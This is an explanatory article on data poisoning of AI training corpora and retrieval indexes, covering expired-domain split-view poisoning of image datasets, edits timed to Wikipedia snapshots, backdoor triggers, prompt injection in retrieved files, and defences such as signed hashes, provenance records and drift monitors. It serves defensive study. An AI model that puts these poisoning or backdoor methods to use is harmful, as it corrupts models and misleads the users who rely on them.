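# Data poisoning of training corpora and retrieval indexes: detection by signed manifests, provenance and drift monitoring

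## How training corpora and retrieval indexes are built, and where poisoned data enters

Data poisoning means deliberately placing corrupted documents, images or labels in data that a machine-learning model learns from or retrieves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted a program that learned to write signatures for computer worms.

Language models take in outside text in two ways. Developers train a model on a training corpus, a collection of text, images or labelled examples, much of it from the web. Later, the model's operator may connect it to a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents. In this setup, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages from the index and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The same web page can end up in both the corpus and the index, and different people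 can tamper with it on each route.

### From a web page to a trained model

When a hobbyist publishes a page comparing bicycle locks on a small website, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, eventually copies it. Many developers start from the crawls that the Common Crawl foundation gives away, which are too large for any staff to read in full. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), one two-week crawl that month collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, and 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive.

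Few developers publish what they do next, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes the process. The team began with 104 Common Crawl dumps holding 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the plain text from the HTML and dropped every address on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Then they removed pages that were too short or too long, contained stock spam phrases, internal repetition or too many symbols, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The lock page passes these filters easily because it is an ordinary length and consists of English sentences, and it would still pass if its author had been paid to recommend a lock that opens with a ballpoint pen.

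The team then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining pool. The team also grouped near-identical documents, such as articles that several sites carry under different headers, and kept the one with the latest crawl date from each group. After a last pass that cut repeated passages out of individual pages, 9.7 billion documents remained. Keeping the latest near-duplicate is a sensible way to stay current, but it also means that if someone changes one sentence of the lock page and the crawler sees the changed version later, the team keeps the changed version.

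A classifier then scored each page for quality. The team had trained it to distinguish sample conversations and forum explanations from general web text, so a high score roughly means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. They sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and sampled more heavily from the upper tiers, repeating some documents. A well-written false page could therefore score high and be sampled more often. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code.

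Tokens are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions slightly. The lock page contributes to many of these small adjustments, but the trained model contains no file that corresponds to the page.

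Other recent pipelines are broadly similar. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, lists a filter for known malicious domains and a classifier for sensitive content. Neither would stop the lock page, which sits on a domain with a clean history and contains nothing sensitive. Records of origin are even more limited. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its pipeline with four well-known ones (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) and marks all four as not extracting page metadata such as the publication date. A developer who wants to know when the lock advice first appeared may have to go back to the raw crawl.

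An outsider can poison training data without access to the developer's machines. A hobbyist with a website can publish whatever he likes on it. If he lets his domain lapse, a stranger can buy it and serve a different page to anyone who still downloads from an old list of addresses. Researchers call this split-view poisoning. Strangers can also contribute directly to wikis and open code repositories. Poisoned data can enter later in training too, when developers tune a model with sample instructions and people's ratings of its answers. NIST points out that developers may collect both from large numbers of contributors, some of whom could be hostile.

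Suppliers matter because hardly anyone assembles a corpus alone. *Olmo 3* took its code from one existing dataset and its mathematical web pages from another. Its scientific papers in LaTeX came from Proof-Pile-2, whose compilers had taken them from RedPajama. Somebody could add or alter items at each handover, and the last recipient sees only the result. A company that builds on someone else's model likewise inherits whatever was in that model's corpus.

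After the download, the corpus sits in storage, where an employee with write access, or an intruder using that employee's password, can change it. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partners including the FBI and cyber agencies from three other countries advise developers to sign a dataset when it arrives, and to abort the training run and audit the data if the database later fails its certificate check.

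### From a web page to a retrieved answer

Suppose a bicycle shop runs an assistant on its website. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from document to answer into six stages, and a page about bike locks can go through all six in an afternoon.

The page starts as an external source, which the shop's crawler fetches or an employee uploads. At the second stage, ingestion and indexing, software splits the page into passages and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The index stores the passages with their embeddings. When a customer asks which lock to buy for a city with a lot of theft, the retrieval stage computes an embedding for the question, finds the nearest passages and often re-ranks them with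 a second model. Context assembly then adds the best few passages to the prompt, and the language model generates an answer from them. The last stage covers delivery of the answer and any correction the operator makes afterwards.

An outsider can poison the index through any source it takes in automatically, such as a public website, a wiki or customer reviews. Some website owners publish llms.txt files for language models to read. Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 crawl and found a few that contained prompt injections, which are text that poses as instructions to the model. A supplier could be the firm that sells the shop a product database or the maker of the embedding model. A tampered embedding model can move chosen passages to the top of the ranking. An insider only has to put a file in the shared folder that the indexer reads.

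NIST defines poisoning attacks as attacks on the training stage. It discusses the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base under indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads at run time. Xu and colleagues, like most researchers on retrieval, call both poisoning. The broader usage is more convenient for choosing defences, since hashes and records of origin apply to both training corpora and retrieval indexes.

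### What attackers want

Some attackers want the system to work badly in general. NIST describes an early example in which Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail. The filter began to reject legitimate mail, which eventually leads users to switch such a filter off.

In targeted poisoning, an attacker, such as a maker of bad locks, wants an assistant to give one false answer to one kind of question and otherwise behave normally, so that nobody investigates.

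A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to assign the false label to any image with the patch. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, such as one that switches off the model's refusals.

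Researchers usually measure poisoning by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned system does what the attacker wanted. Defenders can't see that rate and have to rely on measures such as ordinary accuracy. NIST notes that general degradation usually shows up in accuracy, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Methods that clean a training set by looking for odd examples also work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data. Checks that track the data itself therefore matter more for attacks that don't noticeably reduce accuracy.

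### How long the poison lasts

Poisoned training data takes a long time to affect users, and its effects persist. The web crawls behind *Olmo 3* end on 31 December 2024, and the report dates from late 2025, so a false page from the last weeks of the crawl would have taken most of a year to reach a user. Once the model is trained, deleting the page from the web or the corpus does not change it. The developer can retrain without the page, but this means repeating most of the computation, because developing the base model, the stage that takes in the web pages, used over 90% of the Olmo team's total computing power. NIST lists repairs for backdoored models that take less computation but are less certain to work: pruning parts of the network, retraining, or fine-tuning on further data. It also cites experiments in which backdoors survived both a later user's fine-tuning and additional safety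 training.

A poisoned passage in an index can affect the answer given to the next customer whose question retrieves it. Xu and colleagues stress that it keeps working across questions and sessions for as long as it stays in the store. An operator who finds the passage can delete it without having to repair the model, but finding it is the hard part. The passage can also return after deletion if the crawler fetches the same page again the following night.

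### The checks and the question behind each

The oldest kind of check tests whether an item has changed since someone vouched for it. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. It is useful only if the recipient got the right hash from a trustworthy source, so the publisher adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. A signed manifest applies both to a whole dataset. It lists the files and their hashes, and its signature shows who vouched for the list. A publisher could still show different lists to different people, but this can be detected with a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but never removed.

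All of this depends on someone having looked at the item and vouched for it. A curator does that when compiling a list of images, and the NSA guidance tells downloaders to discard any file that fails its hash check. For raw web crawls, the guidance acknowledges that there are no trusted curators and no curated original to hash. The shop can hash the lock page on arrival and prove next year that it hasn't changed in storage, but the hash can't reveal anything the hobbyist did to the page before it arrived.

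A provenance record shows where an item came from and what people or programs did to it. The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed, append-only database, with each revision signed by whoever made it. Tracking typically begins at ingestion, according to RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a guide to AI security, so the record lacks a page's earlier history unless a supplier provided it. RAND also lists signals for scoring a source's trustworthiness, including citation counts, the author's institution and how well the document fits the topic. Topical fit looks weak against poisoning, because anyone who plants a passage for retrieval will make sure it is on topic.

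Source attribution works backward from a model's output to the documents that caused it. In a RAG system, the candidates are the few passages in the prompt, if someone logged them. For a trained model, there are billions of candidates. In both cases, attribution can start only after someone notices that an answer is wrong.

A drift monitor is a statistical test that raises an alarm when new data or outputs differ from those of a reference period. It might track the share of documents from unfamiliar domains, or their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Gibberish has high perplexity, but a fluent paragraph about locks doesn't, regardless of what it recommends. Data also drifts for innocent reasons. For example, hundreds of pages might change in a week because a lock manufacturer goes bankrupt. An alarm is therefore only a reason to investigate.

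The operator decides separately how to handle a suspect item. Quarantine means keeping the item out of training or retrieval until someone has examined it, which needlessly delays its use if it turns out to be harmless.

Of the 135 works that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 are mainly about poisoning the document store and only 4 are mainly about defending it through integrity checks, provenance and repair. They counted each paper once, by the first point at which its method acts, so the actual gap is somewhat narrower. Most of the other defences act on passages that the system has already retrieved, and often assume that poisoned text looks abnormal. But Xu and colleagues find that recent attacks use fluent text that fits the surrounding corpus.

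Answering the four questions doesn't establish whether an item is true. The hobbyist's page can be signed, match its hash, have a complete provenance record and trigger no alert from the monitor, and still be wrong about the lock. The NSA likewise acknowledges that content credentials, a form of signed metadata for media files, give context about where a file came from but cannot establish that its content is true. For crawled data, the agency suggests looking for agreement, for example by trusting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. This makes the attack harder because an attacker has to poison many sites. Agreement among websites is still a poor substitute for fact-checking, since sites copy from one another, and a developer who wants to use it has to count the copies before deduplication removes them.

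## Expired web domains in image datasets: what a list of hashes prevents

Some of the largest datasets for training image models contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B covers more than five billion captioned images, which would fill several hundred terabytes and are mostly under other people's copyright. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, therefore publishes a list of the images' web addresses and captions. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, it downloaded the images once to measure how well they matched their captions, then discarded them. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the images again from the original websites.

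Suppose an image dataset lists the address of a photo on a hobbyist's website with the caption "steel U-lock on a bike rack", and two years later the hobbyist lets the domain lapse. Whoever buys it can put any picture at the old address. The address and caption in the list stay the same, but everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new owner's picture. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023, revised for publication in 2024) named this split-view poisoning because the dataset's compiler and later downloaders see different content at the same address.

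The attacker can't alter the captions or add addresses to the list. But he controls the addresses on the domain for as long as he pays for it, so he doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

### How much of a dataset is for sale

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over this way. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar offered it for sale, but left out domains that squatters were holding for resale, because buying those tends to be slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table gives their results for six of the ten.

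| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

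Older datasets have lost more of their domains, so someone who buys the expired domains controls a larger share of the images. The buyer would still control more images in the large recent datasets, because 0.05% of LAION-400M is about 204,000 images, whereas 0.61% of FaceScrub is about 600.

A new dataset is also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, during the study, and the team checked it the same day. About 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. The compilers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse before release.

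The study's most quoted figure is $60, which at July 2023 prices was enough to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. Based on the sizes in the table, that is roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M.

### Counting the downloads

An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset only for people who still download images from that domain. To find out who was still downloading, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged every request for an image. Their server answered each request with a "not found" error, so they didn't poison any data.

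About 15 million requests a month came in, many of them from search engines and other crawlers with no interest in the datasets. The team therefore counted an internet address as a downloader only if it passed two tests. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for images in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, 2,401 internet addresses requested images in a month and 64 passed both tests. The first test did nearly all the work, since it alone left 70. (The paper's summary table gives a lower figure for the same dataset, at least 29 downloads a month, without explaining the difference.)

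The order of the requests supported the count. The datasets list their images in random order, and these visitors requested them in exactly that order, which is hard to explain unless they were working through the list. Over six months the team counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Carlini wrote "you have trusted me not to poison you" in the slides for a talk on the study, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, addressing anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in that period.

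The true number is probably higher. A download spread over several machines fails the first test, and so does a download of part of a dataset. Few people download the billion-image collections whole. They more often use smaller subsets, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which take their addresses from the full collections.

### What a thousand images can do

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls as little as 0.01% of a dataset could do harm by changing only the images, since earlier work had assumed that the attacker could also write the captions. They replaced some images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. CLIP computes embeddings for images and texts, and training moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption. To classify an image, the model compares its embedding with those of a list of labels and picks the nearest label.

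The attacker selects images by their existing captions. For the label "apple", the team chose 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) that were hosted on domains available to buy and had captions containing the word, then replaced them all with the same unrelated picture. The model therefore trained on that picture 1,000 times with captions about apples. The team did this for ten labels, each with its own picture, and the finished model gave the false label to six of the ten pictures.

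The second objective was to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP embeddings to block sexual content, so the team placed each of ten harmless pictures at 1,000 addresses whose captions LAION had tagged as unsafe. The paper reports a success rate above 90% in its main text but 90% in the appendix, which would be nine of the ten pictures.

These percentages come from twenty pictures and a single training run. Training CLIP is expensive, so the team ran all the attacks at once, and the experiment doesn't show how much the rates would vary from run to run. The $60 figure comes from a different calculation. For the training test, the team allowed $1,000 per objective, because the attacker needs addresses with suitable captions and the cheapest domains may not have them. Even so, $1,000 is a small sum for attacking a model that took 16 data-centre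 processors to train.

### Looking for a real attack

The opportunity had existed for years, so the team searched for signs that somebody had used it. They looked for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed since the dataset's release.

The researchers had the original image files for Conceptual Captions. For domains with more than ten images, they compared how the pictures looked and found one domain that a squatter had bought and was using to answer every image request with an advertisement. An exact file comparison flagged two more domains, but their owners had only let the registrations lapse for a while and had re-encoded the images.

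LAION-400M was harder to search for poisoning because only the embeddings of the original images remained. By August 2022, nine months after release, 183 million images had embeddings that differed noticeably from the originals. These images came from 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious.

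This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked either dataset on a large scale by then, but weaker evidence against small attacks. The first search skipped domains with ten images or fewer, and the second checked fewer than one in a thousand of the domains with changes. An attacker who needs 1,000 images could use many domains with only a few images on each.

### Checking each image against its hash

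The remedy that Carlini and colleagues propose is a cryptographic hash for every image. It has three steps.

1. When the maintainer first downloads an image, he computes its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint 256 bits long, and publishes it in the same row as the address and caption.
2. Later, the downloader's software fetches whatever is at the address and computes the hash of the file it receives.
3. If the two hashes are equal, the software keeps the image. Otherwise it throws the image away.

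Someone who buys an expired domain can still serve a different picture, but its hash won't match the one in the list, and no one has the computing power to find another file with the same SHA-256 hash. At most, the buyer can make the original picture disappear from the dataset.

A hash can't reveal tampering that happened before it was computed, so it doesn't stop the other attack in the same paper, in which attackers time malicious edits to corrupt Wikipedia's official snapshots. The list also needs a signature, because otherwise an attacker who altered the rows could alter the hashes too.

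LAION released LAION-5B in 2022 but computed the image hashes in early 2023, in response to Carlini's study (LAION, 2024). Since it had discarded its first copies, it presumably hashed a later download. In that case, a matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since early 2023, and if a domain changed hands before then, the list would contain hashes of its new pictures.

Even MD5, an old and weak hash function, should reveal a picture swapped in by the buyer of an expired domain. Carlini and colleagues describe LAION's hashes as SHA-256, but LAION calls them MD5. The buyer would have to match the hash of a file that somebody else made, and nobody has shown a practical way to do that with MD5. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on a different poisoning attack, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and overstates the danger here when it warns that an attacker may easily pad a poisoned file until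 it matches an MD5 hash. MD5 is unsafe, however, if the attacker already owned the page when LAION hashed it, because he could have prepared two pictures with the same hash in advance, so a new dataset has no reason to use it.

### What exact matching costs

The check also rejects images that websites have changed for innocent reasons. Sites often recompress images, crop them, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash, even when the difference is invisible.

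Carlini and colleagues could measure the effect because they had a copy of the Conceptual Captions images downloaded in 2018. Of the 3.3 million originals, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. Dead links had removed 0.4 million images, or 12% of the dataset, and the hash check would remove another 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. A downloader who checked hashes would end up with a third of the original dataset.

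The threefold reduction reported in the paper comes partly from dead links. A fair comparison is with the 2.9 million images someone would get in 2023 without the check. The check shrinks that set by a factor of about 2.6, which is still a very large loss, especially since the search of the same dataset had found no attack. As far as anyone could tell, practically all of the 1.8 million rejections were false alarms.

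The loss grows as the hashes age, so a maintainer can limit it by renewing them. The NSA advises curators to download their own datasets again periodically, and to remove or flag any changed item they cannot confirm is clean. For Conceptual Captions after five years, this would mean examining 1.8 million images. A maintainer could reduce this work by using the two signs from the search for real attacks, accepting changes on domains that have kept their owner and quarantining the rest. Very few of the domains in that search showed both signs. But the rule would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it, and Carlini and colleagues did not test it as a defence.

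### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how an image looks. A typical one records the image's coarse pattern of light and dark in a few dozen bits. If a website recompresses a photo or shrinks it slightly, the pattern stays nearly the same, so the downloader can keep the image. The COYO-700M dataset includes hashes of this kind.

A perceptual hash's tolerance for small changes also helps an attacker. Many different images have the same or similar perceptual hashes, and the hashing method is public, so an attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's. This is infeasible with SHA-256, because even the smallest adjustment changes the whole hash unpredictably, so the attacker can't tell whether he is getting closer. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more of the dataset but would not meaningfully prevent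 their attacks.

The paper supports this with earlier studies in which researchers fooled perceptual hashes, but it reports no test of a model trained on poisoned images altered to pass such a check. In the paper's own test, one picture replaced 1,000 unrelated images, and a perceptual hash would have caught nearly all of those substitutions. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to disguise each copy as a different original, which might weaken the poison. How much is an open question, and the paper lists looser matching as a subject for further research. For now, a perceptual hash is a reasonable defence against squatters' advertisements and careless attackers.

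Loose matching doesn't necessarily save most of the data either. The count of 183 million changed images in LAION-400M came from comparing embeddings, which also tolerates small differences, though the threshold was strict. A downloader who filtered with that threshold would have discarded about 45% of the dataset within a year of its release. Relaxing the threshold would keep more images, but it would also let an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

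### Publishing hashes and checking them

Before the study, two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with hashes of the image files. Both are small collections of celebrity faces, and neither had an official download program, so people wrote their own. The team examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found one per dataset that compared the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so automatically, while PubFig users had to run a second program. The other scripts accepted whatever files the websites sent, even though the hashes were available.

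The original LAION-5B included a hash for each image, but LAION computed it from the image's address and caption so that users could join tables. A new owner of the domain could therefore replace the picture without changing the hash.

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six began to release hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Turning that option on by default could have protected most downloaders.

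The hash check in *img2dataset* is off by default. The documentation on the program's PyPI page recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images will still be good. In practice, users have to decide whether to turn it on before the download starts. By default the program stores a SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file, but users can't easily check these against LAION's list, which contains MD5 hashes. They also can't compute the original files' MD5 hashes from the saved images, because the program normally shrinks every image before saving it.

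LAION also made the hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one." The preference is understandable, since turning on the check immediately removes a large part of the data, and nobody has yet found the attack it prevents in the wild.

The paper's reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new security weakness. The authors agreed that the attack depends on this gap, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade had it. They added that MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC had all appeared without hashes after the paper was first released. The reply is persuasive, although "every" goes too far. *DataComp* (2023), whose CommonPool lists 12.8 billion images, included a SHA-256 hash in each row, labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning."

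### Address lists since 2024

Re-LAION-5B, which LAION released in August 2024, is the clearest case of a maintainer keeping its hashes in use. LAION had withdrawn the original dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. Child-protection organisations hold lists of hashes of such images. LAION compared 16.2 million of these hashes with the ones it had computed to guard against poisoning, which allowed it to remove 2,236 links without anyone opening them.

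The new version has 5.5 billion links, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes each entry as an address with a hash of the image file. LAION says the hashes keep unknown images out of any training set built from the links. This holds only for people who turn on the check. Many of the hashes will also have stopped matching since early 2023 if websites have kept changing their pictures, as they did with the images in Conceptual Captions.

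CommonPool also kept its format, which *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes as a table of URLs, captions and image hashes, with a script that downloads the pictures.

Newer lists link to video and audio. In November 2024, LAION released LAION-DISCO-12M, a collection of 12 million YouTube links. LAION's current catalogue, *Open by default*, includes LAION-BVD, which has 1.3 billion addresses of videos on various platforms. Its short description doesn't mention hashes. Expired domains are much less of a threat to these collections, because YouTube is unlikely to let its domain expire, and a downloader is more likely to find a clip missing than replaced. Exact hashes would also be difficult to use, since a video platform may convert the same clip into several formats and send different files to different visitors.

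Hashes can't protect against PDF files in which the text a person sees differs from the text that software extracts for a language model. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) calls these files "split-view". Both versions of the text are in the same file, so the hash matches for everyone. The study found many text extractors and commercial AI services vulnerable. The defences it tried made the attack harder with fairly little overhead but didn't stop it completely.

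## Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots: when the official copy is the poisoned one

A hash protects an image if the maintainer computes the hash before an attacker replaces the image. On Wikipedia, the attacker can act before the official copy exists. Anyone can edit an article, and editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, doesn't let crawlers scrape the live site. Developers instead build training corpora from the snapshots it publishes of the whole encyclopedia.

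Suppose someone edits the article on bicycle locks at 2:10 pm to recommend a lock that opens with a ballpoint pen. The snapshot program copies the article at 2:15, and an editor restores the old text at 2:20. The false advice was on the site for ten minutes, but it stays in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues, who described this attack in the same paper as the expired domains, call it frontrunning poisoning. The attacker only has to know roughly when the program will reach the article, and doesn't need to own a website or keep control of the article.

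### Predicting the moment of the copy

At the time of the study, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the job took nearly a day. Wikimedia reported its progress live. The speed changed little between snapshots, so each article was copied at about the same time after the start.

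The snapshots don't record when the program copied each article, so the team inferred the times by checking which edits each snapshot included. These estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Forecasts for the next snapshot were correct to within about 30 minutes in most cases. The team added the two errors and assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour.

The researchers also needed to know how long a malicious edit survives. They went through all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reversions by the words editors typically use in their comments, and measured the time between each reversion and the edit before it. Planting malicious edits would have given the most accurate answer, but they considered that unethical and made no edits.

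| Time since the edit | Share of reversions already made |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

About 32% of reversions therefore took more than an hour. The method understates these times, because when someone else edited the article after the vandal, the team measured from the later edit. The data also omit false statements that nobody reverted.

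### What the 6.5% means

An attacker has to edit an article before it is copied into the snapshot, but editing too early gives editors time to revert the change. For each article, Carlini and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the chance that a malicious edit would be in the snapshot, using the copying time least favourable to the attacker that fitted the data. With the best timing, this limit averaged 6.5% across all English articles.

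The 6.5% figure is a success rate per edit. To corrupt that share of English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit every article once, making millions of edits in about a day. The paper says that limits on editing rates and bans on IP addresses would probably prevent this. The NSA guidance omits that caveat when it says that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia".

The 6.5% figure is probably too low for an attacker targeting a single article, because the calculation allows only one attempt per article and a persistent attacker could repeat the edit after each reversion. The paper acknowledges that the best compromise was chosen with hindsight, but this is a minor advantage because an attacker could estimate that compromise from earlier snapshots.

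The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Low results do not necessarily mean low risk. Where edits are rare, as in Slovak and Slovenian, the team could estimate the copying times only roughly, and its cautious assumptions then produced very low estimates.

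Smaller languages also depend more on Wikipedia for training text. The multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. English Wikipedia made up only 1.5% of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. The researchers didn't train a model on a poisoned snapshot, so their percentages measure only how often false text would get into the data.

### Why the checksum matches

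Wikimedia publishes hashes of its snapshot files. In *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), the status page for a snapshot of a test site, it tells downloaders to compare their files with the MD5 and SHA-1 checksums "to check for corrupted files". This comparison catches a broken download or a file that someone altered on a mirror site. It can't catch the bicycle-lock edit, because the edit was already in the text when Wikimedia computed the checksum.

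A digital signature would have the same limitation, because it would prove only that the file came from Wikimedia, which it did. A transparency log wouldn't raise an alarm either, since everyone receives the same poisoned file. Replacing MD5 with a stronger hash function wouldn't help. The evidence of tampering is in Wikipedia's public edit history, which shows that the editor reverted the change five minutes after the page was copied.

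### Random order and a holding period

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the snapshot process. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so the attacker can't tell when the program will reach the article on bicycle locks. Vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, according to the paper, so if copying takes 24 hours, his edit would be online for about a tenth of that time. By this calculation, random order would protect 89.5% of articles (1 − 2.5/24).

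However, the protection depends on how long an edit lasts. An edit that lasts five minutes would have well under a 1% chance of ending up in the snapshot, while one that lasts the whole day would be certain to. By the paper's figures, 10% of reversions take more than a day. Those edits would account for nearly all of the 10.5% that the calculation leaves unprotected, so the true protection is probably somewhat lower. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the false text after an editor removes it.

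The second defence is a holding period. Wikimedia would still copy the article at 2:15 but wait before publishing the copy. If a trusted moderator reverted the false advice during that time, Wikimedia would make the same correction in the copy. It would ignore later edits from everyone else, so that an attacker couldn't use the wait to delete accurate text from the copy or put the false advice back after a moderator had removed it.

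According to the paper, extending the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the reversion rate from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism. But the five-minute figure assumes an attacker who can time edits much more precisely than the study could. If the attacker edits an hour before the snapshot, editors revert about 68% of the vandalism before it is taken, and a one-day window would cut the remainder from 32% to 10%, or to about a third. That is still a large benefit for a day's delay, especially as training corpora are often many months old by the time a model reaches users.

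The NSA guidance recommends both defences, though it describes the second as freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Taken literally, that would stop people from editing Wikipedia during every snapshot, whereas holding back only the copy would let them continue.

A developer could get much of the same benefit without waiting for Wikimedia to change anything. If he trains on a snapshot that is several weeks old, he can check each article's edit history and quarantine the article if editors undid the version in the snapshot soon afterwards. Some of these cases would be ordinary disputes between editors, and he could replace those articles with a later version. Carlini and colleagues didn't test this method, but it uses the same evidence as their holding period.

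All of these methods depend on an editor noticing the false text. Attackers can choose articles that few people watch, or language editions with few moderators. They can also make changes that look acceptable to a human reader but affect a model, such as the hidden watermarks that the NSA mentions. Waiting longer gives editors more time to revert an edit, but doesn't help if no one recognises it as malicious.

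### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The snapshot process has since changed, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, Wikimedia stopped making mid-month snapshots and began publishing a new export alongside the old files (Wikimedia, 2026). It deprecated the old files of complete page histories and of all current pages, but kept the one with current articles, templates and file descriptions.

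With one snapshot a month, an attacker has half as many opportunities, but a poisoned snapshot now stays the newest for a month instead of 11 to 19 days.

The new export also reads from tables that Wikimedia maintains separately, whereas the old process worked through the live articles one after another. Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes the table with the current version of every page as updated daily. The order in which the program reads the articles should therefore matter less. Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* reports a test run in which exporting the full history of English Wikipedia took over 26 hours, but an edit to the live site during that time wouldn't necessarily reach the export. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how predictable the last table update before the export is.

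Wikimedia's stated aims were simpler code and a more reliable export. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* adds two more aims, guaranteed service levels and the chance to switch off the old process. None of these task descriptions mentions poisoning, random order or a holding period. A short hold would have fitted the original plan, since *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* aimed to publish the files with a delay of at most two days.

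The separate tables could also create a new problem if corrections fail to reach them. Wikimedia's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists duplicate revisions and inaccurate reconciliation, and one participant asks whether the data have been missing page deletions. If they have, a malicious article could remain in the export after editors deleted it from the site.

Developers can also avoid the public schedule. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers snapshots on a schedule the customer controls and a live stream of every change, according to its page *hugging face dataset*. The stream includes vandalism, but also the edits that revert it. To frontrun a corpus built this way, an attacker would need to know when the developer planned to stop updating it and start training.

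In April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise added revert-risk data to its service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. Revert-risk scores estimate how likely editors are to undo a change, so a developer could use them to quarantine suspect entries before they are reverted. The scores would probably work better on obvious vandalism than on plausible false claims.

### Web crawls without an editor

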